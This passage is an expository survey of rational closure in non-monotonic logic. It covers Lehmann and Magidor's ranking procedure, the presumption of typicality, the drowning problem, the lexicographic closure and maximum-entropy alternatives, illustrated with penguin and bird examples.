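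In the penguin and alarm examples, specificity and priority to typicality give the same answer. Every penguin is a bird, so the assertion about penguins is logically more specific. Break-ins are more specific than the power being on only in the looser sense that we expect the power to be on during a break-in. Lehmann suggests that we get this expectation from the presumption of typicality "or, preferably" from that of independence. Only independence can provide it, because we normally expect no break-in, so a break-in is already atypical. We must therefore presume independence to establish that break-ins are the more specific case, and then use specificity to overrule another presumption of independence. Lehmann left the exact relationship between specificity and priority to typicality open.

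Typicality also takes priority regardless of how many presumptions are on each side. A later example in the same paper has this form. Birds normally sing, nest in trees and fly, while penguins normally swim and do not fly. We learn that a penguin either does not swim, or neither sings nor nests in trees. The presumption of independence favours singing and nesting in trees, which would mean that the penguin does not swim. The presumption of typicality favours swimming, because penguins normally swim. Lehmann concludes that the penguin swims, even though it then does neither of two things that birds normally do.

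### Avoidance of junk

Lehmann also reminds readers to avoid "junk", meaning gratuitous additions. The finished relation should be "least" in some sense among the acceptable ones, and at a minimum, no acceptable relation should be smaller than it.

The conditional bird |~ not-green looks like a gratuitous addition to a knowledge base that contains only bird |~ fly. But this requirement does not make the presumption of typicality unnecessary, because no rational relation that contains bird |~ fly is strictly smaller than the one given by the two-level model. To prove this, suppose that some strictly smaller rational relation contains bird |~ fly.

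1. Each comparison between two situations corresponds to an assertion in the relation, so the smaller relation can make only comparisons that the two-level model makes, all of which place a level 0 situation below a level 1 situation. It also cannot rule out any situation, since the two-level model rules out none.
2. Suppose it keeps one of these comparisons, with s on level 0 more typical than t on level 1. Let u be any other situation on level 0. By modularity, u is more typical than t or less typical than s. It cannot be less typical than s, since both are on level 0, so it is more typical than t.
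3. Let v be any other situation on level 1. By modularity again, v is more typical than t or less typical than u. It cannot be more typical than t, since both are on level 1, so it is less typical than u. The relation therefore keeps all the comparisons, and is not smaller after all.
4. If it keeps none of them, all eight situations tie. Some of the most typical birds then do not fly, and bird |~ fly fails.

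So we need another sense of "least". Lehmann and Magidor had already suggested one, explaining it as a debate between two people who share a knowledge base. Suppose Ann's relation contains (bird and green) |~ fly and comes from the ranked model that puts only the birds that do not fly on level 1. Bob's relation comes from our two-level model. Each may object to an assertion that only the other accepts. The person challenged can answer by pointing to an assertion that only the objector accepts, if it concerns a case the objector considers more usual.

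Ann objects that Bob accepts bird |~ not-green. Bob has no answer, because Ann considers nothing more usual than a bird. Bob objects that Ann accepts (bird and green) |~ fly. Ann answers that Bob accepts bird |~ not-green, and that he ranks birds as more usual than green birds. Ann wins, so the presumption of typicality favours her relation. When one relation wins against every rival in this way, Lehmann and Magidor call it the rational closure.

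### "As typical as possible"

More recent papers state the presumption as a principle about situations. *On the disjunctive rational closure of a conditional knowledge base* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2025) says that we should assume a situation to be as typical as possible, given the knowledge base. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak, 2026) says the same but adds an exception for when our knowledge gives us reason to believe otherwise. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (Carr, Leisegang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as regarding things as typical without evidence to the contrary, and traces the idea to Lehmann and Magidor.

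That attribution is partly right. The name comes from the 1995 paper, but there the principle concerns a choice between two assertions, with no reference to levels. The recent wording applies the name to an earlier picture of situations on levels. That picture comes from 1992, when Lehmann and Magidor described a construction that lets all situations "sink as low as they can".

For green birds, the two formulations agree. In the two-level model, the green bird that flies is on level 1, although the knowledge base does not require this. If we move it down to level 0, all the birds on that level still fly, so bird |~ fly still holds. We then no longer expect birds not to be green, and we conclude that green birds fly. The two birds that do not fly must stay on level 1, because moving either down would make bird |~ fly fail.

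The newer formulation also defines "convincing reason" precisely. We have a reason to think a case atypical when the knowledge base prevents its situations from moving to a lower level. In the Nixon diamond, if a Republican Quaker were among both the most typical Republicans and the most typical Quakers, one of the two assertions would fail, whether or not that person was a pacifist. Typical Republicans and typical Quakers can both be on level 0, so Republican Quakers must be on a higher level.

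This works only if we can put every situation as low as possible at the same time, without lowering one forcing another up. Booth and Varzinczak cite a proof by Laura Giordano and colleagues that a single ranked model achieves this. They therefore distinguish using typicality to compare situations within a model from using it to compare whole models. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (Booth, Casini and colleagues, 2018) had also described rational closure as a preference for models in which as many situations as possible are as plausible as the knowledge base allows. Lehmann's partial guide to choosing between two assertions thus becomes a rule for choosing a single model that settles every question.

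Some of the answers go beyond what Lehmann's wording directly covers. If the knowledge base contains only bird |~ fly, the lowest possible arrangement also yields not-fly |~ not-bird, meaning that something that does not fly is normally not a bird. Booth and Varzinczak consider this conclusion arguably unwarranted because, in their view, bird |~ fly means that birds that fly are more typical than birds that do not, and implies nothing about things that are not birds.

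However, we can reach the same conclusion from Lehmann's principle if we apply it to derived assertions as well as to those in the knowledge base. Given bird |~ fly, the six rules let us conclude, with no information about Tweety, that Tweety either is not a bird or flies. Suppose we learn that Tweety does not fly. Under rational monotonicity, we must either keep our conclusion, and so infer that Tweety is not a bird, or have expected from the start that Tweety flies. We have no reason to expect an arbitrary thing to fly, so the presumption favours inferring that Tweety is not a bird. Lehmann accepts inferences of this kind. Someone who rejects both options has an objection to rational monotonicity, and Booth and Varzinczak go on to study a weaker rule.

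The newer formulation also extends easily to named individuals. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (2026) places each individual on the lowest level compatible with the information about it, so that as many defaults as possible apply to it.

"As typical as possible" does not cover the presumption of independence. Suppose again that the knowledge base contains bird |~ fly and bird |~ not-green. It rules out level 0 for all green birds but allows them on level 1, whether or not they fly. Green birds that fly and green birds that don't are therefore equally typical, even though the fliers violate only one default and the others violate both. We reach no conclusion about whether green birds fly. The lowest possible arrangement is the same two-level model that violated the presumption of typicality when bird |~ fly was the only assertion.

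Lehmann explains the difference by distinguishing two readings of "birds fly". On the prototypical reading, it means that typical birds fly, so we can't use it to infer whether a bird we already know to be atypical flies. On the presumptive reading, we presume that any bird flies unless we have evidence to the contrary. Despite the names, the presumption of typicality goes with the prototypical reading, while the presumptive reading requires the presumption of independence. Parent's description of Lehmann's "presumptive reasoning" is also a description of independence, since it has us assume that the properties of a class hold for its members unless there is evidence to the contrary, as in Parent's example of the wings of penguins.

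## How does rational closure make every situation as typical as possible?

Rational closure puts every situation on the lowest level that the knowledge base permits, then draws its conclusions from those levels. Lehmann and Magidor showed how to compute the levels using only ordinary checks for logical consistency.

### Ranking the defaults

The procedure treats each default as an ordinary if-then statement. The material version of a |~ b is the statement that a is false or b is true, and a situation violates the default if a is true in it and b is false. For example, a bird that does not fly violates bird |~ fly, but a flying bird or a stone does not.

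1. Begin with all the defaults in the knowledge base.
2. Take the antecedent of each default, the part to the left of |~, and check whether it is consistent with the material versions of all the defaults together. It passes if it is true in at least one situation that violates none of them.
3. Give rank 0 to the defaults whose antecedents pass. Set aside the others, which Lehmann and Magidor call exceptional.
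4. Repeat the check using only the defaults set aside. Those that pass this time get rank 1, and so on. Stop when no defaults remain, or when all the remaining ones fail.

We can then rank any proposition, even one that isn't in the knowledge base. The rank of a proposition a is the number of the first round, counting from 0, whose defaults are consistent with a. If a is inconsistent even with the defaults left at the end, it has no rank, and the reasoner rules it out.

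Rational closure contains a |~ b if a has a lower rank than (a and not-b), or if a has no rank. A ranked proposition counts as lower than an unranked one.

Lehmann and Magidor define a as exceptional when the six preferential rules lead a reasoner with no information to expect that a is false. They prove that this happens exactly when a is inconsistent with the material versions of the defaults, which is what the consistency check tests. If a is inconsistent with them, the rules yield the expectation that a is false, because they turn each default c |~ d into the expectation, given no information, that c is false or d is true, and the rule And combines these expectations. If a is consistent with them, then a is true in some situation that violates no default. That situation on its own is a preferential model of the knowledge base, so the rules cannot yield the expectation that a is false.

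### The penguin example in full

Suppose that birds normally fly, that penguins normally do not, and that every penguin is a bird. Lehmann and Magidor write a strict rule, one without exceptions, as an assertion with a contradiction on the right, so the third rule becomes (penguin and not-bird) |~ contradiction. Its material version is that nothing is both a penguin and not a bird.

- **Round 0.** A flying bird that is not a penguin violates nothing, so "bird" passes and bird |~ fly gets rank 0. "Penguin" fails, because a penguin would have to be a bird, and so fly, and also not fly. "Penguin and not-bird" fails because it contradicts the strict rule.
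- **Round 1.** Two assertions remain. A penguin that is a bird and does not fly violates neither, so penguin |~ not-fly gets rank 1. The strict rule fails again.
- **Round 2.** Only the strict rule remains, and its antecedent still contradicts it. The procedure stops, and "penguin and not-bird" has no rank.

Each situation belongs on the level of the first round whose defaults it does not violate. With three basic propositions, there are eight situations.

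| Bird? | Penguin? | Flies? | Level | Highest-ranked default it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0 | None |
| No | No | No | 0 | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | None |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | Birds fly (rank 0) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Birds fly (rank 0) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | Penguins do not fly (rank 1) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Excluded | Penguins are birds (strict) |
| No | Yes | No | Excluded | Penguins are birds (strict) |

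A situation's level is therefore 0 if it violates no defaults. Otherwise, it is one above the rank of the highest-ranked default it violates, regardless of how many it violates.

The rank of a proposition is the lowest level on which it is true. "Bird" has rank 0 and "bird and not-fly" has rank 1, so bird |~ fly holds. "Penguin" has rank 1 and "penguin and fly" has rank 2, so penguin |~ not-fly holds. Bird |~ not-penguin also holds. A bird that does not fly may or may not be a penguin, since level 1 contains one situation of each kind. Lehmann and Magidor approve of this because there could be other flightless birds. The levels also imply that things that do not fly are normally not birds, which some researchers dispute.

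If we add the property "red", which no default mentions, each situation splits into a red version and a non-red one. Both stay on the original level because they violate the same defaults.

- "Bird and red" has rank 0, since a red bird that flies and is not a penguin violates nothing. "Bird and red and not-fly" has rank 1. Hence (bird and red) |~ fly.
- "Penguin and red" has rank 1, and "penguin and red and fly" has rank 2. Hence (penguin and red) |~ not-fly.

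"Bird" and "bird and red" have the same rank, so we do not conclude that birds are normally not red. The same holds for penguins. The six rules alone would not give us either of the two conclusions about red animals.

*Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) sets out an algorithm for another way to run the test. We discard the defaults of rank 0, then those of rank 1, and so on, until the rest are consistent with what we know, and then reason from the rest by ordinary logic. If we know that Tweety is a red penguin, we have to discard "birds fly", but we can keep "penguins do not fly" and deduce that Tweety does not fly. Because we discard whole ranks at a time, we would also lose a default that birds have wings, and could no longer conclude that penguins have wings.

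### The lowest ranked model

The semantic definition of rational closure, unlike the procedure, explicitly makes situations as typical as possible. It compares the ranked models of the knowledge base one situation at a time. Booth and Varzinczak number the levels from 0 without gaps and put excluded situations on an infinite level above all the others. One model is at least as low as another if it puts no situation on a higher level than the other does. Giordano and colleagues showed that one ranked model of the knowledge base is at least as low as every other, and rational closure contains whatever holds in that model.

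A short argument shows why lowering one situation never forces another up.

1. Give each situation the lowest level that it has in any ranked model of the knowledge base.
2. Take any default a |~ b in the knowledge base, and let s be one of the lowest a-situations in this new arrangement. Some ranked model M of the knowledge base has s on the same level.
3. No a-situation is lower than s in M, because it would then be lower than s in the new arrangement too. So s is one of the most typical a-situations in M.
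4. Since a |~ b holds in M, b is true in s. The new arrangement therefore satisfies a |~ b, and by construction no ranked model is lower anywhere.

*A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (2018) uses a construction of this kind, a "ranked merge" of all the ranked models, for description logics, which are formal languages for describing classes of objects. Combining the models by keeping each situation's lowest level gives the rational closure, whereas keeping only the assertions they all share gives nothing beyond the preferential closure.

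The ranking procedure finds the same model. On level 0 of any ranked model, no situation can violate a default in the knowledge base. If a default's antecedent is true in a situation on level 0, that situation is among the most typical in which the antecedent is true, so the consequent must be true there too. The antecedents that failed in round 0 are therefore false everywhere on level 0. The most typical situations in which they are true are on level 1 or higher, so no situation on level 1 can violate the defaults set aside in round 0. The same reasoning applies to each level in turn. Since the procedure puts each situation on the first level that meets these conditions, no ranked model can put it lower.

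The levels found by the procedure also satisfy every default. If a default has rank n, its antecedent is false in every situation on levels below n, and no situation on level n violates it.

Booth and Varzinczak point out that the presumption of typicality applies both within a model and between models. Within a model, a reasoner who learns a assumes that the actual situation is one of the lowest a-situations. Between models, the reasoner prefers the model in which situations are lowest. We need both, because a reasoner can apply the presumption correctly within a badly chosen model. Take the two-situation model of bird |~ fly in which the only green bird does not fly. A reasoner who uses this model and assumes that a green bird is as typical as possible will conclude that it does not fly, but only because the model excludes flying green birds without a reason.

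The infinite level deals with this, because excluding a situation then counts as putting it as high as possible. Other presentations leave excluded situations out of the model. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) describes the version by Giordano and colleagues, which compares only models that contain the same situations. It therefore also requires the models to be canonical, meaning that they contain every situation the knowledge base allows. Without this requirement, no comparable model would be lower than the two-situation model. *Rational Closure in SHIQ* (2014) reports that Giordano and colleagues also studied a version that lets truth values vary between the compared models, and proved that it agrees with the first version when the first version's models are canonical.

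Lehmann and Magidor's own model-theoretic construction starts from a preferential model and moves each situation down to the lowest level the order permits. In the model of four birds, the ordinary flier is more typical than the other three, the ordinary penguin is more typical than the flying penguin, and the injured bird is comparable with neither penguin. The construction therefore gives the levels in the table, with the ordinary flier on level 0, the injured bird and the ordinary penguin on level 1, and the flying penguin on level 2.

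Sinking also makes the injured bird more typical than the flying penguin, although the original order did not compare them. A reasoner told only that Tweety is one or the other will now conclude that Tweety is the injured bird. The defaults force the flying penguin up to level 2 but let the injured bird sink to level 1, and rational closure treats this difference in level as a difference in typicality.

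### The original definition

Lehmann and Magidor first defined rational closure without levels, using the order on rational relations behind the debate between Ann and Bob. In a given relation, one case is more usual than another if a reasoner who is told that at least one of them holds concludes that the second does not. A rational relation R is preferable to another, S, if two conditions hold.

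- S contains an assertion a |~ b that R lacks, and S also contains everything that R contains about cases that are more usual than a in R.
- For every assertion c |~ d that R contains and S lacks, S contains some assertion that R lacks about a case that is more usual than c in S.

Under the first condition, the defender of R can raise an objection that the defender of S cannot answer, and under the second, the defender of R can answer every objection from the defender of S. The rational closure is the rational extension of the knowledge base that is preferable to all others.

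To see how this discourages unneeded exceptions, suppose a rival to rational closure uses the penguin levels but moves the red penguin that does not fly from level 1 to level 2. All the defaults still hold, but the rival relation contains penguin |~ not-red, which rational closure lacks. The two relations have the same level 0, so they agree about every case more usual than a penguin, and the rival's defender cannot answer the objection to this extra conclusion.

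The rival's defender can object in turn that rational closure contains (penguin and red) |~ not-fly. But the rival relation contains an extra assertion about penguins, and it ranks penguins as more usual than red penguins. The defender of rational closure therefore wins by pointing to that assertion.

An unneeded exception may let the reasoner avoid a conclusion about an unusual case, but it always adds a conclusion about a more usual one, and the ordering gives priority to the more usual case.

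Lehmann and Magidor proved that no relation is preferable to itself and that the order is transitive, so at most one relation can be preferable to all the others. They also proved that every finite knowledge base has such a relation and that the ranks describe it correctly.

An infinite knowledge base may have no rational closure. In Lehmann and Magidor's example, there is a basic proposition p(n) for every integer n, and the knowledge base contains p(n) |~ p(n+2) and p(n) |~ not-p(n−2) for each n. These assertions make p(n+2) more usual than p(n), so the even-numbered propositions form one endless chain and the odd-numbered ones another. A rational relation has to interleave the two chains in some way. But we can add one to every number, or shift only the even-numbered propositions along their chain, without changing the knowledge base. Because the rational closure is unique, these shifts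 would have to leave it unchanged too, but no interleaving stays the same under all of them.

The ranking procedure also doesn't work here. Every antecedent fails in round 0, so no proposition p(n) has a rank, and the test would rule them all out even though the six rules leave them all possible.

### System Z

Judea Pearl published his own version of the construction, System Z, in 1990. In System Z, a default gets the lowest rank if some situation makes its antecedent and consequent true and violates no default in the knowledge base. This is the same check as Lehmann and Magidor's, because any situation that makes the antecedent true without violating the default also makes the consequent true. Pearl also ranks situations by the defaults they violate in the same way.

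Craig Boutilier showed in 1991 that a single preferential semantics gives both rational closure and 1-entailment, Pearl's name for what follows in System Z. Boutilier extended a modal logic, a logic of what is true in other possible worlds, so that it could also describe worlds inaccessible from the current one. This was enough to state the preference for some models over others as axioms within the logic.

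Richard Booth and Jeff Paris later gave another simple construction for finite languages. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* notes that they extended it to knowledge bases that also record which assertions the reasoner does not accept, something the original language cannot express. Casini and Straccia list Pearl's construction and that of Booth and Paris among several that yield the same relation.

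People reached the same relation by very different routes, which is some evidence that it is natural. This is weaker evidence that the relation is correct, because all the routes share the assumption that situations fall into levels.

### How the closure responds to changes in the knowledge base

Rational closure lets a reasoner write down a conclusion and use it later as if it had been in the knowledge base from the start. Lehmann and Magidor proved that adding any assertions from the closure to the knowledge base leaves the closure unchanged, a property called cumulativity.

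Adding a default that already holds in the lowest model leaves the levels unchanged. The lowest model is still a model of the enlarged knowledge base. Its other models were all models of the old knowledge base too, so none can be lower.

Lehmann and Magidor also proved a more general "loop" property. If several knowledge bases form a circle in which the closure of each one contains the next, they all have the same closure.

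A similar argument shows that knowledge bases with the same ranked models have the same rational closure, however they are worded. For example, the pair bird |~ fly and bird |~ not-green has the same rational closure as the single assertion bird |~ (fly and not-green), although Lehmann's presumption of independence treats the two differently.

Adding a default that the closure does not contain can remove conclusions. For example, bird |~ fly alone lets us conclude that green birds fly, but we can no longer conclude this after adding bird |~ not-green.

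Rational closure supports more conclusions than the six rules only when we have learned something about a case. Without any information, both give the same expectations, because level 0 contains exactly the situations that violate no default. Rational closure also rules out nothing that the six rules leave possible, at least for the finite knowledge bases considered here.

Rational closure depends on which propositions we treat as basic. Booth and Varzinczak prove this with an example like this one. If we know only that the alarm is normally silent, rational closure lets us conclude that the alarm is normally silent when it rains, since nothing connects rain with the alarm. If we replace "the alarm is silent" with "it is not raining" throughout, the knowledge base becomes "normally it is not raining", and the conclusion becomes "when it rains, it is normally not raining", which rational closure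 rightly excludes.

The presumption that rain is irrelevant to the alarm rests partly on our using separate basic propositions to describe them. Booth and Varzinczak show that some changes of description are harmless, such as swapping the names of propositions or using a letter for "it is not raining" where we had used it for "it is raining". But they also prove that no method can preserve its conclusions under every substitution if it keeps all the assertions in the knowledge base and draws no conclusions beyond those of rational closure.

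### The cost of computing it

The semantic definition is impractical for calculation because it would require listing every situation, and a hundred basic propositions give 2^100 of them. The ranking procedure avoids listing them. Every round except possibly the last ranks at least one default, so n defaults need at most n + (n − 1) + ... + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 consistency checks, or 5,050 for a hundred defaults. We need to rank the defaults only once, and each new question then takes a number of checks proportional to n.

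The individual checks can still be hard, because each tests whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a set of formulas, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Lehmann and Magidor conclude that computing rational closure is not much harder than that problem. If all the material versions are Horn formulas (roughly, rules with a list of positive conditions and at most one positive conclusion), the whole calculation takes polynomial time.

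Anyone who can compute rational closure can also compute the more cautious preferential closure. Jürgen Dix noticed that a |~ b follows by the six rules exactly when rational closure rules out a altogether after we add a |~ not-b to the knowledge base.

Relying on ordinary consistency checks has also helped researchers add defaults to existing reasoning systems. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* does this for DL-Lite, a family of description logics designed for querying large databases. Even with defaults, query answering stays in the very low complexity class AC0 when complexity is measured by the amount of data.

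Dennison and colleagues wrote a program that follows the semantic definition more closely. They used answer set programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for one. Their program tries different assignments of ranks to defaults, rejects those that lead to conflicts, and keeps the ranks as low as possible. In their tests, it ran faster than InfOCF, an existing solver. Each side of a query can contain only a single basic proposition or the negation of one.

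### Rational closure without situations

Casini and Straccia have recently tried to obtain rational closure without ordering situations. In their models, one function lists each proposition's relevant effects, and another lists the conditions under which the proposition may hold. A model satisfies a |~ b if b follows logically from some listed effect of a, and a is a listed condition for b. Every set of assertions has a characteristic model, which satisfies exactly those assertions.

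The construction of the closure starts with the characteristic model of the knowledge base, extends it until it satisfies the six rules, and ranks the defaults as before. Each proposition then inherits the conclusions of any default that has the same rank as the proposition and an antecedent that the proposition implies. Finally, the construction applies the six rules again.

Suppose that birds fly and that birds that are penguins do not. "Sparrow and bird" has rank 0 and implies "bird", so it inherits the conclusion that it flies. "Penguin and bird" has rank 1, and the only default of that rank is that birds that are penguins do not fly, so it does not inherit flight. This is close to Lehmann's first formulation of the presumption of typicality, in which monotonicity holds unless there is a reason to override it.

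Casini and Straccia state that the result is exactly rational closure, but the inheritance step as printed seems too narrow for that. If the knowledge base contains only bird |~ fly, the proposition "it does not fly" inherits nothing because it does not imply "bird". So the six rules do not yield not-fly |~ not-bird, which rational closure contains. Letting propositions also inherit from derived assertions would supply the missing conclusion.

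Casini and Straccia acknowledge that the method is a theoretical tool. Its running time is polynomial in the number of logically distinct propositions that the language can express. Three basic propositions give 256 of these, and five give more than four billion.

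## What should be presumed about a case already known to be exceptional?

The presumption of independence supports the conclusion that penguins have wings even though they do not fly, but rational closure does not. Suppose a knowledge base contains four defaults: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. (All four allow exceptions, including "penguins are birds".) A bird that has wings, flies, and is not a penguin violates none of them, so the two defaults about birds have rank 0. Every penguin violates at least one, so the two defaults about penguins have rank 1.

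To decide whether penguin |~ wings holds, we compare the most typical penguins that have wings with the most typical penguins that lack them.

- A penguin that is a bird, has wings and does not fly violates "birds fly", which has rank 0. It is on level 1.
- A penguin that is a bird, lacks wings and does not fly violates both "birds fly" and "birds have wings". Both have rank 0, so it is on level 1 too.

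In rational closure, a situation's level depends only on the highest-ranked default it violates, so if a penguin already violates "birds fly", lacking wings as well doesn't change its level. Flightless penguins with and without wings therefore have the same level, and we conclude nothing about whether penguins have wings.

Researchers call this the drowning problem because the default about wings is lost along with the default about flight. *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) uses the name "inheritance blocking" for the particular case in which an exceptional class fails to inherit a property. The problem also appears outside propositional logic. Leisegang and colleagues give an example in a logic that represents several standpoints.

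Lehmann and Magidor knew that in rational closure no information about normal cases bears on abnormal ones, and they defended this. In an example they got from Pearl, most Swedes are tall and fair, and Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure supports no conclusion about whether Jon is fair, and they thought this was the only sensible result when a knowledge base can record only the assertions a reasoner accepts. If we later find that most short Swedes are fair, we can add that. But suppose we had presumed that Jon is fair and then found that only half of short Swedes are. We could not remove the presumption by adding that short Swedes are normally not fair, because that would be false.

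We can block the presumption that green birds fly by adding that birds are normally not green. This remedy is not available for short Swedes, because the knowledge base already implies that Swedes are normally not short.

Lehmann and Magidor proposed that a reasonable system should accept everything in the rational closure and may accept more if the result is still a rational relation. They left open whether any natural construction of this kind lets exceptional classes inherit more properties.

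### Two readings of a default

Lehmann offered such a construction in 1995, based on the distinction between the prototypical and presumptive readings of a default. He separated the readings with a version of the Swedes example that has just two defaults, which we can write as "Jon is normally tall" and "Jon is normally fair". We then learn that Jon is not both tall and fair, so at least one default has failed, but we do not know which.

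On the prototypical reading, neither default applies because we now know that the situation is not typical, so we cannot even conclude that Jon is tall or fair. On the presumptive reading, we presume that Jon is either tall or fair, because we have evidence against one of the defaults but no evidence that both fail.

Lehmann held that rational closure is the correct formalisation of the prototypical reading, and that Reiter's default logic was meant to capture the presumptive one. The two readings almost coincide for a single default and differ clearly only when several defaults interact. If Lehmann is right, rational closure's treatment of penguins is correct under the prototypical reading, but someone who means "birds have wings" as a presumption needs a different construction.

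### Counting violations, rank by rank

Lehmann's construction is the lexicographic closure. It uses the same ranks as rational closure but takes every violated default into account.

1. For each situation, count the violated defaults of each rank.
2. Write the counts in a row, starting with the highest rank. Defaults that have no rank, such as strict rules, come before all the others.
3. To compare two situations, find the first place where their rows differ. The situation with the smaller number there is more typical.

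The name comes from dictionaries, which order words this way. In 1993, Salem Benferhat and colleagues had independently proposed a similar construction in which the user chooses the priorities of the defaults.

The wings example has four basic propositions, which give sixteen situations. In *Connecting Lexicographic with Maximum Entropy Entailment*, Bourne and Parsons counted the violated defaults in each situation. The first number in each pair in the table is the number of violated defaults about penguins (rank 1), and the second is the number about birds (rank 0).

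| Situation | Violations | Level in rational closure | Level in lexicographic closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a bird nor a penguin | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Other bird, flies, has wings | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Other bird, lacks either flight or wings | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Penguin and bird, has wings, does not fly | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Other bird, lacks both flight and wings | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Penguin and bird, lacks wings, does not fly | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
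| Penguin and bird, has wings, flies | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Penguin but not a bird, does not fly | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Penguin and bird, lacks wings, flies | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Penguin but not a bird, flies | (2, 0) | 2 | 5 |

The most typical penguins with wings have the pair (0, 1), and the most typical penguins without wings have (0, 2), so penguin |~ wings holds. Penguins still normally do not fly, because every flying penguin has at least one violation of rank 1.

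If two situations have different rows of counts, one always ranks above the other, and situations with the same row tie. The rows therefore sort situations into levels. This makes the model ranked, so the lexicographic closure obeys rational monotonicity. *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* credits this result to both Lehmann and Benferhat's group.

The new levels also preserve the order of the old ones and only break ties. If s is below t in rational closure, then t violates some default of a higher rank than any that s violates. So t has the larger number at the first place where their rows differ, and s stays below t. The lexicographic closure therefore keeps every conclusion of rational closure about a case that has a rank.

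Lehmann proved that we can reach the same conclusions by choosing defaults instead of ordering situations. Given what we know, we keep as many of the highest-ranked defaults as we consistently can, then as many as we can of the next rank, and so on. If several choices are equally good, we accept only what follows from each of them. For a penguin, the best choice drops "birds fly" and keeps the other three defaults, which together imply that the penguin has wings. Rational closure would drop both defaults about birds.

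We never have to drop a default whose rank is at least that of the case we are considering. We only have to choose which more general defaults to drop, unless the case is exceptional even within its own class. In an example adapted from Lehmann, an office is normally open, lit and heated, but when it is closed, it is normally dark and unheated. We learn that it is closed but lit. This is doubly exceptional, so rational closure gives no conclusion about the heating. In the lexicographic closure, we conclude that the office is unheated, as we would for any closed office, because an unheated office violates only one of the defaults about closed offices and a heated one violates both.

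Lehmann's definition differs from rational closure in how it treats strict rules. Violating a strict rule is more serious than violating any number of ordinary defaults, but it is not impossible. If we learned that Tweety is a penguin and not a bird, although the knowledge base strictly excludes this, we would still draw only consistent conclusions. The closure can therefore lack a strict rule that the knowledge base contains. Lehmann thought that this suited the presumptive reading but also described a variant that rules such cases out. Haldimann, Beierle and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionals, Infeasible Worlds, and Reasoning with System W*, likewise find that the definition needs a slight change for the closure to include every assertion in the knowledge base.

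### Why count, and why put specificity first?

David Poole's system treats one situation as more typical than another only if the defaults it violates are a proper subset of those the other violates. Lehmann rejected this approach, which may seem more cautious, "for rationality's sake", using an example about musicians to show that it violates rational monotonicity.

Suppose that birds normally fly, sing and nest in trees, and consider three birds that are otherwise normal. The flightless bird violates only the default about flight, the silent bird only the one about singing, and the silent ground-nester those about singing and nesting. If we compare these sets of violations by inclusion, the silent bird is more typical than the silent ground-nester, and the flightless bird is comparable with neither. When we learn that a bird is one of these three, we conclude that it is not the silent ground-nester,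 but we have no view about whether it is the silent bird. If we then learn that it is not the silent bird, we have to give up our conclusion, because nothing ranks the flightless bird above the silent ground-nester. Counting violations instead would rank the flightless bird higher, because it violates one default and the silent ground-nester violates two.

This argument works only for someone who already accepts rational monotonicity. It gives no independent reason to think that failing to sing and to nest in trees is stranger than failing to fly. The count also depends on how many defaults someone happened to write down.

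Rational monotonicity does not explain why specificity comes before the number of violated defaults. Lehmann points out that either could be the main criterion, with the other breaking ties, and the order would still be modular. Lehmann justifies putting specificity first by the priority of typicality over independence. A simpler reason is that putting number first can contradict the knowledge base. Suppose that birds normally fly and normally fly south for the winter, and that every penguin is a bird but penguins normally do not fly. A penguin that stays on the ground violates both defaults about birds, while one that flies south violates only the default about penguins. If the total number of violations mattered most, we would conclude that penguins fly south.

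### Giving each default a cost

An alternative is to let several violations of general defaults together count as much as one violation of a specific default. Moisés Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Judea Pearl had proposed such a method, based on the principle of maximum entropy. They treated defaults as constraints on probabilities and chose the distribution that satisfies the constraints while adding the least further information. This gives each default a weight, and a situation is less typical the greater the total weight of the defaults it violates.

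If the four defaults in the wings example are equally strong, the penalty is 1 for violating a default about birds and 2 for violating a default about penguins. The penguin defaults have a larger penalty because even an ordinary penguin has a penalty of 1, for not flying, and an exceptional penguin must have a higher one. A penguin with wings has a penalty of 1 and a penguin without wings has a penalty of at least 2, so we again conclude that penguins have wings. Bourne and Parsons show that this conclusion follows however strong each default is.

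Lehmann found a case where the two methods disagree. Suppose we learn that a penguin either flies or lacks wings. There are three leading possibilities:

- It is a bird that neither flies nor has wings. This violates both defaults about birds, with a total cost of 2.
- It is a bird that flies and has wings. This violates "penguins do not fly", which costs 2.
- It is not a bird, does not fly and lacks wings. This violates "penguins are birds", which costs 2.

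Under maximum entropy the three tie, so we cannot conclude that the penguin is a bird. In the lexicographic closure, two violations of rank 0 are less serious than one of rank 1, so we conclude that the penguin is a bird that neither flies nor has wings. Lehmann did not offer this as an argument for either method. But rational closure agrees with the lexicographic closure, since only the flightless, wingless bird is on level 1. Maximum entropy with equal strengths therefore loses a conclusion that rational closure supports, and Lehmann and Magidor had said that a reasonable system should not do this.

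Bourne and Parsons proved that the lexicographic closure is a special case of maximum entropy when defaults can differ in strength. We only have to make the penalty for violating each default larger than the total penalty for violating all defaults of lower rank. In the wings example, penalties of 1 for defaults about birds and 3 for defaults about penguins are enough to break the tie.

The strengths implied by the lexicographic closure can look odd. In one of Bourne and Parsons's examples, bears are dangerous and like honey, teddies are bears but are not dangerous, and teddies with loose glass eyes are dangerous. To reproduce the lexicographic closure, their algorithm gives "bears are dangerous" a strength of 1 and "teddies with loose glass eyes are dangerous" a strength of 7, though nothing suggests that the second default is so much more reliable. They conclude that it is better to state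 strengths openly and use maximum entropy.

That is good advice for someone who knows the strengths, but a knowledge base of conditional assertions does not record them, and treating them all as equal is also an assumption. A defender of Lehmann can also reply that a default's rank is meant to determine which default should give way when two conflict, not to measure the default's reliability.

### Sensitivity to presentation

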